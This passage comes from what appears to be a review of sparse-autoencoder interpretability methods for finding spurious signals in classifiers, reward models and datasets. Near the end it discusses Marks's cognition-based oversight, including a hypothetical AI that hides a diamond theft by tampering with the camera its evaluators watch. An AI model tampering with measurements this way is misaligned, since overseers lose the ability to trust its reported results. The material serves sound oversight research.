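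To test whether real features are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. It rebuilt each direction from about four parts, chosen from 2,304. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

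These parts only approximate the directions, explaining 55% of their variation. Some are also odd. For example, the feature for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. A developer could still use the method on the few features a judge decides to keep, to check whether one labelled as a profession contains a gender component.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a complete list of indivisible concepts, because small dictionaries leave concepts out and large ones combine them. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task, but a developer who has only an ambiguous set cannot easily tell which size that is.

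### Another seed, another list

Changing only the random seed that sets a dictionary's starting weights changes which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They matched the features of the two dictionaries one to one to make the paired directions as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

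Only 42% of the features were shared between dictionaries. Dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but some had good labels. One such feature detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on the detection test.

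Overlap between dictionaries decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training. Plain ReLU dictionaries with a sparsity penalty, the kind Marks and colleagues used for Pythia-70M, were more consistent than TopK ones.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between dictionaries. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one dictionary had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. The 75% does not contradict the 42%, because they compared only decoder directions and used a different model, layer and dictionary size.

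The features that rarely reappeared were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable features did, even when four times as many were removed. Their labels also described surface patterns more often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels and 11% of the labels for stable features.

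Individual unstable features did not reappear across dictionaries, but together they occupied much the same part of the activation space in each one. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the dictionaries often divide the same region along different axes. Information about a concept may therefore be present in every dictionary even when only some of them have a recognisable feature for it.

These features can matter when checking a classifier, even though they have little effect on next-word prediction. Unstable features often detect rare surface patterns, and a shortcut may be one of those patterns, such as a code that one hospital prints on its reports. That code hardly helps the language model predict text, but a classifier trained on the hospital's data could rely on it heavily.

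None of these comparisons shows whether ablating either of two matched features has the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablated a feature from one dictionary, separately ablated its match from a dictionary trained with another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

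| Model and layer | Features per dictionary | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Features that passed with all four other seeds, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

No pair passed when the second dictionary had random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. One pair passed in a third control, which used dictionaries trained on artificial noise. So the matches are far better than chance, but an ablation that works with one dictionary often has no single equivalent in another.

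Two features can point in the same direction and still be active on different inputs. Li measures the combined disagreement at the edited layer with

layer error = 1 + r² − 2·r·c·ρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the features' strengths across many image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If c and ρ are both 0.95 and r is 1, the error is 0.195. If ρ drops to 0.7 while c and r stay the same, the error rises to 0.67. A cut-off of 0.25 on this error correctly predicted the full test's result for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. At DINOv2's layer 6, this check added about a hundredth of a second per pair, while running the later layers took just over one second.

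The low pass rates may be less of a problem for SHIFT than they appear, because SHIFT removes a whole set of features, and two sets could remove the same gender information even if no two features in them match. Li tried replacing one feature with a weighted combination of features from the other dictionary, which raised the number of passing pairs only slightly, but each combination still imitated a single feature. A more relevant test would repeat SHIFT on the biographies with dictionaries from several seeds, have someone judge each list of features, and compare the gender accuracy of the edited classifiers.

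### Tests where the true concepts are known

Nobody can count the concepts a dictionary misses in a real model, because nobody has a full list of that model's concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore uses artificial activations, as did Chanin's test of the SCR score. It generates them from 16,384 known concepts, each represented by a direction in a 768-dimensional space. Some concepts are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific concept occurs only when its general one does.

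One recommendation is to train dictionaries with 4,096 features, because dictionaries for real language models probably also have fewer features than the model has concepts. At that size, at least three quarters of the concepts cannot have their own feature. The shortage also makes mixing more likely, because a feature that blends several concepts can lower the average error more than a feature that represents only one.

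Even the features that the dictionaries did learn were imperfect detectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each feature to the concept with the closest direction and tested how well the feature's activity indicated that concept. The best design, Matryoshka, averaged an F1 of about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common concepts averaged 0.974. When more features were allowed to be active, the dictionaries missed fewer occurrences but raised more false alarms.

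Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to feature quality. A design called matching pursuit, which picks its active features one after another, reconstructed the activations best, but its features matched the true concepts poorly. When the concepts overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but its features matched them less well.

Every concept in these tests is a single direction, and the dictionaries still miss and mix concepts. This counts against the idea that dictionaries fail only because real concepts are not single directions. The size of the problem in a real model remains uncertain, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess how many concepts there are and how strongly they are correlated. Their test is also lenient on rare concepts, since even the rarest is meant to occur about once in 2,000 samples, or 100,000 times during training.

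### Checking for a missing concept

A developer can first measure how much the reconstruction error affects the classifier. At the probe's own layer, the error contributes exactly w·ε̄ to the score, and the gradient method gives an estimate for earlier layers. The developer should then compare the contribution between classes. If it averages +0.8 for nurses and −0.8 for professors, the error helps the classifier tell them apart. If it averages +0.8 for both, the error only shifts the offset. Reading the biographies with the largest contributions may suggest which concept is missing.

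This measurement does not show whether the missing concept is the intended signal or a spurious one. Two signals in the error can cancel out, and a shortcut that affects one biography in a hundred hardly changes the average. The measurement also misses absorption, because an absorbed concept is in the reconstruction, not the error.

Someone who suspects that the classifier has learned a particular concept can train three probes for it, one each on the activations, their reconstructions and the reconstruction errors. The labels have to come from data outside the ambiguous set. If none of the probes works, the model probably doesn't represent the concept in a linear form. If the probe on the errors works but the one on the reconstructions doesn't, the dictionary has left the concept out. If the probe on the reconstructions works but no single feature detects the concept well, the concept is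 spread over several features.

A probe that detects a concept in the reconstruction errors does not prove that the dictionary omits it. The sparsity penalty lowers every active feature's strength, which leaves a little of each concept in the error, and a sensitive probe might detect it. A successful probe also does not show that the classifier uses the concept. Finally, probes can test only for concepts that someone has already thought of.

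Retraining after ablation tests whether a removed signal can return. In the experiment with the cut dictionaries, gender accuracy was still 68.8% after retraining, which clearly suggests that much of the gender information remained. Measuring gender accuracy requires a balanced set. A developer without one can swap pronouns and names instead, but must again already suspect that the classifier uses gender.

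The developer can also test for missing concepts without suspecting a particular one, by ablating every feature on the list, including those the judge wanted to keep, then retraining the probe and testing it on held-out data from the ambiguous set. If accuracy is still near 99%, something outside the list predicts the labels almost perfectly. It may be harmless, since biographies contain many weak signs of profession, so a high score is a reason to try a longer list or another dictionary, not proof of a hidden shortcut.

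Comparing the lists from several dictionaries can reveal a concept that one of them missed by chance. If each dictionary independently has a 30% chance of giving a concept a recognisable feature, five dictionaries will all miss it 17% of the time. The dictionaries need different seeds for this comparison. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

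Reading five lists of 67 features would take about 11 hours at two minutes per feature. Li's layer error could shorten this by identifying features that do nearly the same thing, so a person judges them only once. But more seeds help little with rare concepts. If each dictionary has a one in a thousand chance of learning a feature for a concept, all five will miss it 99.5% of the time, and their agreement may give the developer false confidence. Training on text closer to the task raises the chance of finding the concept more than adding another seed does, so at least one of the dictionaries should be trained on such text.

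## Comparison with simpler methods, for known and unknown concepts

Training a dictionary and reading its features takes far more work than training a probe or reading a sample of the data. The value of the extra work seems to depend mainly on whether the developer can name the concept beforehand. If a hospital suspects that its X-ray classifier recognises images from the emergency department, it can label some images by department and test for that directly. Without a specific suspicion, it first needs a way to find candidate concepts.

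### Detecting a concept that someone has already named

When a developer has labelled examples of a concept, the simplest way to detect it is a plain probe on the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared plain probes with probes on sparse autoencoder features across 113 binary classification tasks. The tasks included identifying front-page headlines and the names of basketball players.

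They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and took the activation at the last token. For a feature probe, they chose the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those. The simpler methods used the whole activation and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, small neural networks and two other standard techniques.

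If you try enough feature probes, some will beat the plain methods by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore selected a method for each task by its AUC on validation data, then recorded that method's AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the plain methods and once with feature probes added. For example, the best plain probe might have an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while a feature probe has 0.91 and 0.87. Adding the feature probe would then lower the final result from 0.89 to 0.87, because it would be selected for its higher validation AUC.

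With plentiful and balanced training data, feature probes were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them as an option slightly lowered the average test result. The researchers had expected features to be more useful when the data was poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less able to fit noise. But adding feature probes did not improve the average result when there were very few training examples or when one class made up only 5% of the data. In a direct comparison, a feature probe also did no better than logistic regression when many of the training labels were wrong.

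Logistic regression was also usually better when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and then in French translations. A single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on the English sentences and 0.64 on the French ones, because it was never active on the French phrase. A person reading its label, "mentions of living rooms", would have had no reason to expect this failure.

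Kantamneni and colleagues also tried a method close to SHIFT, with a language model as the judge. For three of these tasks, the model ranked eight features by relevance, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on the altered test data by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question. For the third task, they contradict themselves by reporting a gain from dropping features and then concluding that the task needs all eight. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change of data, so spurious features were probably not the main reason the feature probes failed.

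In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a more practical task, recognising when a user is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful. Their 4,046 training examples combined harmful and harmless requests. They added jailbreaks, texts designed to make a chatbot comply anyway, to some of the harmful requests. They also turned some harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. A further 3,850 test examples came from other sources and used different jailbreaks.

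A plain linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on examples from other sources. The best single feature could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features fit the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on examples from other sources. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

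Some of the gap comes from what the dictionary omits. Smith and colleagues measured this loss by training linear probes on the reconstructions. With the original dictionary, these probes had an AUC 0.002 lower than the plain probe's on new examples of the same kind, but 0.048 lower on the examples from other sources. A developer who tested only on examples of the same kind would have concluded that the dictionary had lost almost nothing relevant.

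After these and similar results elsewhere, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one of its tools. The evidence clearly favours the plain probe for detecting a concept that someone can name and label. Using features to remove a named concept from a classifier also showed no clear advantage on the biographies, since deleting gendered words worked about as well.

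### Why one study found features ahead

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached the opposite conclusion about detection. They trained classifiers to recognise jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic posts in several languages. Classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features had macro F1 scores above 0.8, and often outperformed a probe on the activations or a classifier based on word counts.

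The set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Kantamneni and colleagues | Gallifant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used for the features | Last one only | All, added together |
| Features used | Usually 16 or 128 | Whole dictionary, 16,000 to 131,000 |
| Feature values | Measured strengths | 1 if the total strength exceeds 1, otherwise 0 |
| Tokens used for the plain probe | Last one only | Last one only |
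| Measure | AUC | F1 |

The mismatch in tokens is the most important difference. Gallifant and colleagues gave the feature classifier information from the entire text, while the plain probe received only what the model had carried forward to the last token. If a post opens with an insult and ends with a remark about the weather, a feature for insults still contributes to the total, but the activation at the last token may contain little trace of the insult.

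Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much this matters on 60 of their datasets. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, the feature probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. When the feature probes used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6%. The researchers then gave the plain probe access to all the tokens too. For activations h_1 to h_n, this probe computes

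score = a_1·(v·h_1) + a_2·(v·h_2) + … + a_n·(v·h_n)

The weights a_1 to a_n add up to 1, and a token gets a large weight if its activation lines up with a second learned direction. The probe can therefore learn which tokens to weight heavily as well as what to detect in them. With this method available, the feature probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

Much of the advantage that Gallifant and colleagues found could therefore come from using more of the text. This is uncertain because neither team gave the plain probe all the tokens on the exact tasks where features did best. Kantamneni and colleagues found that replacing strengths with zeros and ones made no significant difference, but they did not use the whole dictionary, as Gallifant and colleagues had. A suitable control would average the activations over all the tokens, as the biography probe does, and train a plain probe on that average.

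Using thousands of features may also have made the classifiers less fragile. The classifiers that Gallifant and colleagues trained on English posts were moderately less accurate on other languages, whereas the living-room feature alone was hardly better than guessing on French.

### The argument for looking for unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these failures are little evidence about the best use of sparse autoencoders. They accept that other methods may be better for acting on a known concept, but claim that sparse autoencoders are especially good for discovering unknown ones. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher cannot name the answer in advance, though the concept itself may be familiar. For instance, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that surprising headlines get more clicks.

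They begin with the negative results, in which the researchers always chose the concept in advance. Besides the tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, they discuss an evaluation on 500 concepts in which four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected concepts better than a sparse autoencoder. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than a sparse autoencoder at making a model write about a chosen concept.

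They then explain why we should expect simpler methods to win such comparisons. A plain probe can use information that the dictionary discards, and developers have trained language models to follow instructions, so asking one for a concept works well. This part of the argument is convincing, and the reconstruction losses that Smith and colleagues measured support it.

They add that the positive results come from tasks where the goal is to find the concept. In one example, researchers at Anthropic studied how a language model wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and a feature for rabbits was active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". The researchers confirmed with interventions that the model had planned the rhyme. They could hardly have trained a probe for rabbits beforehand without knowing which word the model would choose.

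That contrast does not fully establish the claim, because the two groups of studies also differ in how demanding their tests were. The negative results come from direct comparisons with strong alternatives. The rabbit example shows that features can reveal something interesting, but Peng and colleagues do not describe anyone trying and failing to find the same thing with another method.

The most important premise is that a dictionary's list of concepts is short enough to search and precise enough to be useful. If the rabbit feature were active for every animal, it would not have shown that the model planned this particular rhyme. A plain probe produces only one direction, for the concept in its labels, so it provides no list. But other methods can also list candidates. A program can rank words by how well they predict a label, and a language model can read examples from two classes and suggest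 differences. Researchers have to test in each setting whether a dictionary's list is better than the lists from these methods.

Peng and colleagues argue that an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in detection, because someone can check the result. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, a person or a language model can mark which headlines are about protests and compare the clicks. This check doesn't use the feature, so it doesn't matter if the feature missed some protest headlines.

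This check protects against false suggestions, but it can't find concepts that are missing from the dictionary. If a classifier was trained on an ambiguous set, the check also can't show which signal it uses, since female pronouns and nursing vocabulary would both pass.

Peng and colleagues cite some recent successes in using sparse autoencoders for known concepts, and they do not claim that the method is useless for this purpose. They also acknowledge that someone who cares mostly about known concepts could accept their whole argument and still see no reason for more research on dictionaries.

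### Searches in which nobody had planted the answer

The main evidence for discovery that Peng and colleagues present is HypotheSAEs, a method from 2025 for finding out which concepts in a collection of texts predict some outcome. Rajiv Movva, who led that work, is also a lead author of the position paper. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps:

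1. Pass a vector representing each whole text through a sparse autoencoder to get a list of feature strengths.
2. Use a statistical method, such as a regression with a sparsity penalty, to select the features that best predict the outcome.
3. Show a language model texts on which a selected feature is strongly active and texts on which it is silent, and ask it to describe the difference.

Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more engagement". The method has been useful on news headlines, where the outcome was engagement, and on speeches from the US Congress, where it was the speaker's party. The dictionary for the speeches included features for the national debt, postal reform and people named Katie or Kathryn.

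Testing such hypotheses requires texts that were not used to select the features. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features, none of them related to engagement. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will appear related by chance. All 50 would pass again if tested on the same headlines, but only two or three should pass on new ones.

Peng and colleagues report that HypotheSAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the other methods they tested, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The other methods included prompting a language model, topic models, short word sequences and a version of HypotheSAEs without the sparse autoencoder. This is better evidence for the discovery claim than the rabbit example because other methods were tried on the same task. In an audit, though, concepts that predict the label are only candidates for what the classifier has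 learned.

Kantamneni and colleagues found two flaws in published datasets while reading features. One was in CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text had an AUC of only 0.76 on it. When the researchers read sentences on which the feature and the label disagreed, they found that many labeled grammatical were actually ungrammatical.

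They then had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences. The vote contradicted 25% of the labels, while native speakers who checked the dataset earlier had contradicted 13%, so some of the disputes may be the language models' mistakes. On the disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. Yet the two methods had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the undisputed ones. For example, a loss of 10 points on the undisputed three quarters would cancel a gain of 30 points on the disputed quarter.

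The other flaw was in a dataset for distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's. One feature had an AUC of 0.82 even though it seemed to respond mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. A classifier could therefore score well on this dataset without learning anything about how people write.

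Plain probes were enough to find both flaws. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences in CoLA. For the ChatGPT dataset, the researchers applied their plain probe to 2.8 million tokens of The Pile and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Kantamneni and Engels were at first more optimistic about features, but in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they describe their later results as substantially more negative.

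However, they looked for the flaws with plain probes only after the features had revealed them. Someone who already knows about the full stops will recognise the pattern in a list of punctuation marks, while someone else might dismiss the list as noise. The result therefore shows that the plain probe contained the necessary information, but not how often a person would have noticed it.

Smith and colleagues had a similar experience with their harmful requests. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples seemed to detect question marks. They found that all the harmful examples were instructions, while the harmless set included questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the probes. As they point out, this helped the plain probe, which could otherwise have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on new data. Features were therefore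 useful in this project for finding an unknown concept, even though they were worse for detecting a known one.

The researchers were unsure whether they would have noticed the question marks using plain probes alone, though they thought other methods could plausibly have worked given more time. A plain probe can make it hard to find every flaw in a dataset that has several. Suppose the probe gives a text 3 points for a question mark and 1 point for ending in a bracket. Nearly all the highest-scoring texts will contain question marks, so a person reading them may not notice the brackets. A feature list can show the two as separate entries. The person using the plain probe could remove all the question marks, retrain and look again, but they would have to repeat this for each flaw.

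A dictionary from a different model can also help when the purpose is to find flaws in the data. Smith and colleagues suggest using a model that already has published dictionaries to inspect a dataset before training a larger model on it.

### What reward models reward

Chatbot developers collect human judgements about which of two replies is better, then train a reward model to predict those judgements. The reward model scores new replies during the chatbot's training, so any spurious signal it has learned can affect how the chatbot behaves. Usually nobody has planted these signals or knows all of them.

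In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) searched for features in a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. They took the 2,000 pairs of replies with the largest differences in reward, estimated every feature's effect with attribution patching, and checked the 300 most important features by ablating them one at a time. They then wrote their own replies to test their interpretation of each feature.

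Several of the preferences the reward model had learned were plainly undesirable. Web addresses and the phrase "I don't know" lowered the reward. A correct answer about the capital of France scored higher if it was followed by "Thank you. No problem!", and a correct reply could score higher if it included an admission of being wrong. Ablation confirmed that the features mattered, but they usually accounted for only part of the effect. Removing the five most important features for web addresses still left a gap in reward, perhaps because the concept was spread across many more features in the dictionary.

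One reader asked whether the researchers could have found the same things by reading replies with high and low scores, as developers already do. Another reader counted phrases in the training data. When only one reply in a pair contained a web address, people had preferred the reply without it in 940 of 1,139 pairs (83%). When only one contained "I don't know", they had preferred the reply without it in 230 of 395 pairs (58%).

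A list of phrases ranked by such percentages would probably have revealed the problem with web addresses. "I don't know" would have ranked much lower, below many phrases that scored above 58% by chance or for good reasons. But the reader counted these two phrases only because the features had already pointed to them. The counts also describe the human judgements, so they cannot show what the reward model learned from those judgements. Riggs replied that features help a person work out which part of an edited reply changed the score, since adding or removing a phrase often changes the punctuation or length too.

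In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined human judgements directly by training a small sparse autoencoder on each of seven preference datasets. Each autoencoder's input was the difference between the vectors representing two replies, so each feature represented a way the replies differed, such as one using emojis. Each autoencoder had only 32 features, with about four active per pair. A person can read all 32 in an hour, so no ranking is needed to shorten the list.

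A language model wrote a description of each feature from five pairs of replies. To check the description, another language model read only that description and decided which reply in each of 300 new pairs fitted it better. The researchers kept the feature if these decisions correlated significantly with the feature's actual strength, after correcting for the number of features tested. They then used a regression to estimate how much each remaining feature affected people's choices between replies of the same length.

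| Dataset | What one reply does | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14% |

The result for refusals matters because LMArena users often preferred toxic content to a refusal. When the researchers corrected the labels on the harmful examples, a reward model trained on the data improved by 37% on a safety test without doing worse overall.

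For some pairs, annotators had explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. A language model judged that the explanation matched at least one active feature in 60.4% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The features therefore contain information about why people chose as they did, although the 33.3% rate for random features suggests that many descriptions are broad or that the language model accepted loose matches.

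Together, the features improved on guessing by 84% as much as a regression on the full vectors did, and by about two thirds as much as a fine-tuned reward model did. A developer might accept weaker predictions in return for a list she can read. But an average pair has four of the 32 features active, so the average feature is active on about one pair in eight. A shortcut that affects one pair in a thousand is therefore unlikely to get its own feature.

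Two other papers apply dictionaries to reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) sorts features by whether their activity correlates with human approval. Of the features that do correlate, one responds to calculation and programming, and another to ethical concerns such as privacy. This sorting cannot separate intended signals from spurious ones, because a feature for long replies would count as positive if people chose long replies. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* looks for features that make a reward model judge inconsistently when a reply is only paraphrased. Such inconsistency is a better sign of a spurious signal, because paraphrasing barely changes the quality of the content.

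### Image classifiers

Simple methods are harder to apply to images because a picture has no words to rank or delete. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested features on a network that sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on the network's last set of activations, which covers a 7-by-7 grid of positions, and picked eight features that seemed to show recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and biplane struts.

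For each feature, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most and intervened in one of two ways, either blurring part of the photograph or ablating the feature inside the network.

| Intervention | Predictions that changed | Same intervention on a random region or feature |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Ablate the feature at that position | 0% | 0% |
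| Ablate the feature everywhere | 0% | 0% |

The features pointed to regions that mattered to the classifier. But ablating a feature at all 49 positions lowered the score for the correct aircraft by only 0.098 on average, about 2% of the drop caused by blurring the wider region. Ablating it at one position had even less effect, which is expected because the network averages over all positions before classifying.

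Blurring the landing gear removes everything the network could have learned from that part of the picture, including what other features represent, while ablating one feature leaves the others in place. A confident classifier can also lose some of its evidence without changing its answer. Sharma likewise concludes that the evidence is spread over many features and positions.

This is a reason not to rely on single-feature ablations, but only a weak argument against SHIFT, which removes dozens of features together. Sharma also chose the eight features because they were easy to recognise, whereas SHIFT would have ranked them by their effect on the classifier. All eight concerned aircraft parts, so the experiment did not test whether ablation can remove a spurious signal such as an airline's colours.

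The spurious signal in the bird pictures is known to be the background, and Kirichenko and colleagues eliminated most of the errors in the worst group just by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. A developer who suspects the background and has an outline of the bird in each picture would need a strong reason to search for background features instead.

A method like *Discover-then-Name* (2024) could at least supply a list of named features when nobody suspects a particular signal. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same space, and names each feature by finding matching words in a large vocabulary. It then trains an image classifier on the named features. If "bamboo" and "lake" had large weights in a bird classifier, a reader would probably be suspicious. But the names would need checking, because Bal found that such matches can be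 wrong.

### What a fair test of discovery needs

In the studies of dataset flaws and reward models, people found real problems by reading features, but nobody gave another group the same task without telling them the answer. To start a fair test, an organiser would train many classifiers, each with a different spurious signal or none. The organiser would write down the signals in advance and keep the balanced test sets private. Choosing the signals before looking at any dictionary would prevent a bias towards concepts that have a clear feature.

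The signals should vary in difficulty. Some could be single words, for which a ranked word list ought to do well, and others could be formatting, such as a final full stop. The most informative signals would depend on context, such as whether a message is sarcastic. A few should affect only a small share of examples, because dictionaries often miss rare concepts.

The judges must not know which signal a classifier has learned, or whether it has learned one. The test should include clean classifiers because judges can guess. A judge who answers "gender" for every set of biographies will be right about the nurses and professors without having examined anything, but the same answer will be a false alarm on a clean classifier.

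Each classifier would go to a separate group of judges for each method, since anyone who had found the signal with one method would recognise it with another. One group would get a feature list, and another would get the training texts, the classifier's scores, a ranked word list and a plain probe that they could run on general text. If a language model writes labels for the feature group, the other group should be able to ask the same model to compare the two classes. Both groups should have access to the same general text, because examples of male nurses in The Pile could help either one.

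Both methods must also get the same amount of time. Reading 67 features at two minutes each takes about two and a quarter hours. In that time, someone could read nearly 270 short biographies at half a minute each, including those on which the classifier was least certain. If the organiser had to train a new dictionary for the test, they should report the training time and compute separately, since a developer using a published dictionary would not need to train one.

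The organiser should score whether each judge named the right signal, how long they took and how many false alarms they raised. Each judge should then edit the classifier to remove the signal, and the organiser should measure the edited classifier's worst-group accuracy on the balanced set. The edit is worth testing because a judge might name the signal correctly but be unable to remove it, as happened with web addresses in the reward model.

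Such a test needs to be fairly large. Suppose judges found the signal 70% of the time with features and 50% of the time without them. A study would need about 93 independent attempts with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, so a few striking examples for or against features would not be enough.

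## When people cannot tell the intended concept from a substitute

A reader who finds a feature for "she" on the list can see that it has nothing to do with nursing. Samuel Marks, first author of the SHIFT paper, was thinking of harder cases, in which even an expert might not be able to tell the intended concept from its substitute.

Marks was concerned that developers train AI systems to get good ratings from human evaluators. If an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and its evaluators check on the diamond through a camera feed, the system would get the same ratings for preventing a theft as for hiding one by tampering with the camera. Most proposals for catching this work only if evaluators can tell the good system's outputs from the bad system's. Marks proposed examining how a system arrives at its outputs, which he called cognition-based oversight.

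### Two classifiers that agree wherever anyone can check

In 2024, Marks turned this into a narrower problem, discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers. An instance of it has three parts:

- a task described in words, such as "decide whether the diamond is in the vault", which determines the correct label for every input
- an ambiguous set of inputs for that task
- two classifiers that give the same output on every input in the ambiguous set, although one is more accurate on the task as a whole

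Someone has to work out which classifier is more accurate. They can use the ambiguous set and both classifiers' activations, but no labelled examples from outside the set. The profession-only and gender-only probes from the first section are such a pair. Marks's other two examples are harder:

| | Biographies | Measurement tampering | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended concept | Profession | The diamond is in the vault | The statement is true |
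| Substitute | Gender | The diamond appears on camera | Smart people think it is true |
| Ambiguous set | Female nurses, male professors | Cases where the camera is accurate | Statements people judge reliably |
| Where the two differ | Male nurses, female professors | Cases of tampering | Statements people get wrong |

In the hard version of the problem, the person can use general text but no task data from outside the ambiguous set. In the relaxed version, they also get unlabelled inputs from outside that set, such as data from vaults where someone may have tampered with the camera. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), from Redwood Research, provides four datasets for the relaxed version. Marks preferred the hard version because a developer may not have many of these outside inputs.

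How much the unlabelled inputs help depends on the concepts. The relaxed version of the biography task would be easy, because anyone who reads a male nurse's biography can supply the missing label. But when people get a statement wrong, they can't find its correct label just by reading it.

To choose between two classifiers with SHIFT, a person would read SHIFT's list of the features each one uses and pick the classifier with fewer features that look out of place. The biography experiment had only one classifier, and 55 of its 67 features looked out of place. Counting features is crude, because feature splitting can turn one spurious concept into ten entries. Adding up the features' effects would probably be safer.

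### Marks's objection to his own method

Marks expected SHIFT to fail on the truth example. One classifier in that example gives the best guess of a model with more knowledge than any person, and the other gives a smart person's best guess. Both classify "Paris is the capital of France" as true, but they may give different answers about whether any input can make a long, complicated program do something harmful.

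For the sake of argument, he assumed that the dictionary captures all the important concepts. He also expected the search for influential features to go mostly well. The difficulty comes when someone reads the features, and the argument has roughly four steps:

1. A reader works out what a feature means from the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes.
2. On statements that people can judge reliably, a feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart humans" are active on the same inputs.
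3. On other statements the two features may differ, but the reader does not know which one matches the truth.
4. The reader therefore cannot tell which feature is which, and choosing between the features is as hard as choosing between the classifiers was.

| Statement | "True" | "True according to smart humans" |
|---|---|---|
| True, and people believe it | Active | Active |
| False, and people reject it | Silent | Silent |
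| True, but people reject it | Active | Silent |
| False, but people believe it | Silent | Active |

The last two rows suggest that the reader could do worse than guess. If she makes the same mistakes as other people, the second feature will seem correct on every statement and the first will seem wrong on some, so she would remove the first, which is the one she ought to keep.

The second step may be too strong. A feature for human belief might also be active on text about opinion polls or exam answers, which would reveal that it represents human belief. A person could look for this in general text, but the model may not use the same feature for a poll as for judging a statement.

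### Three replies

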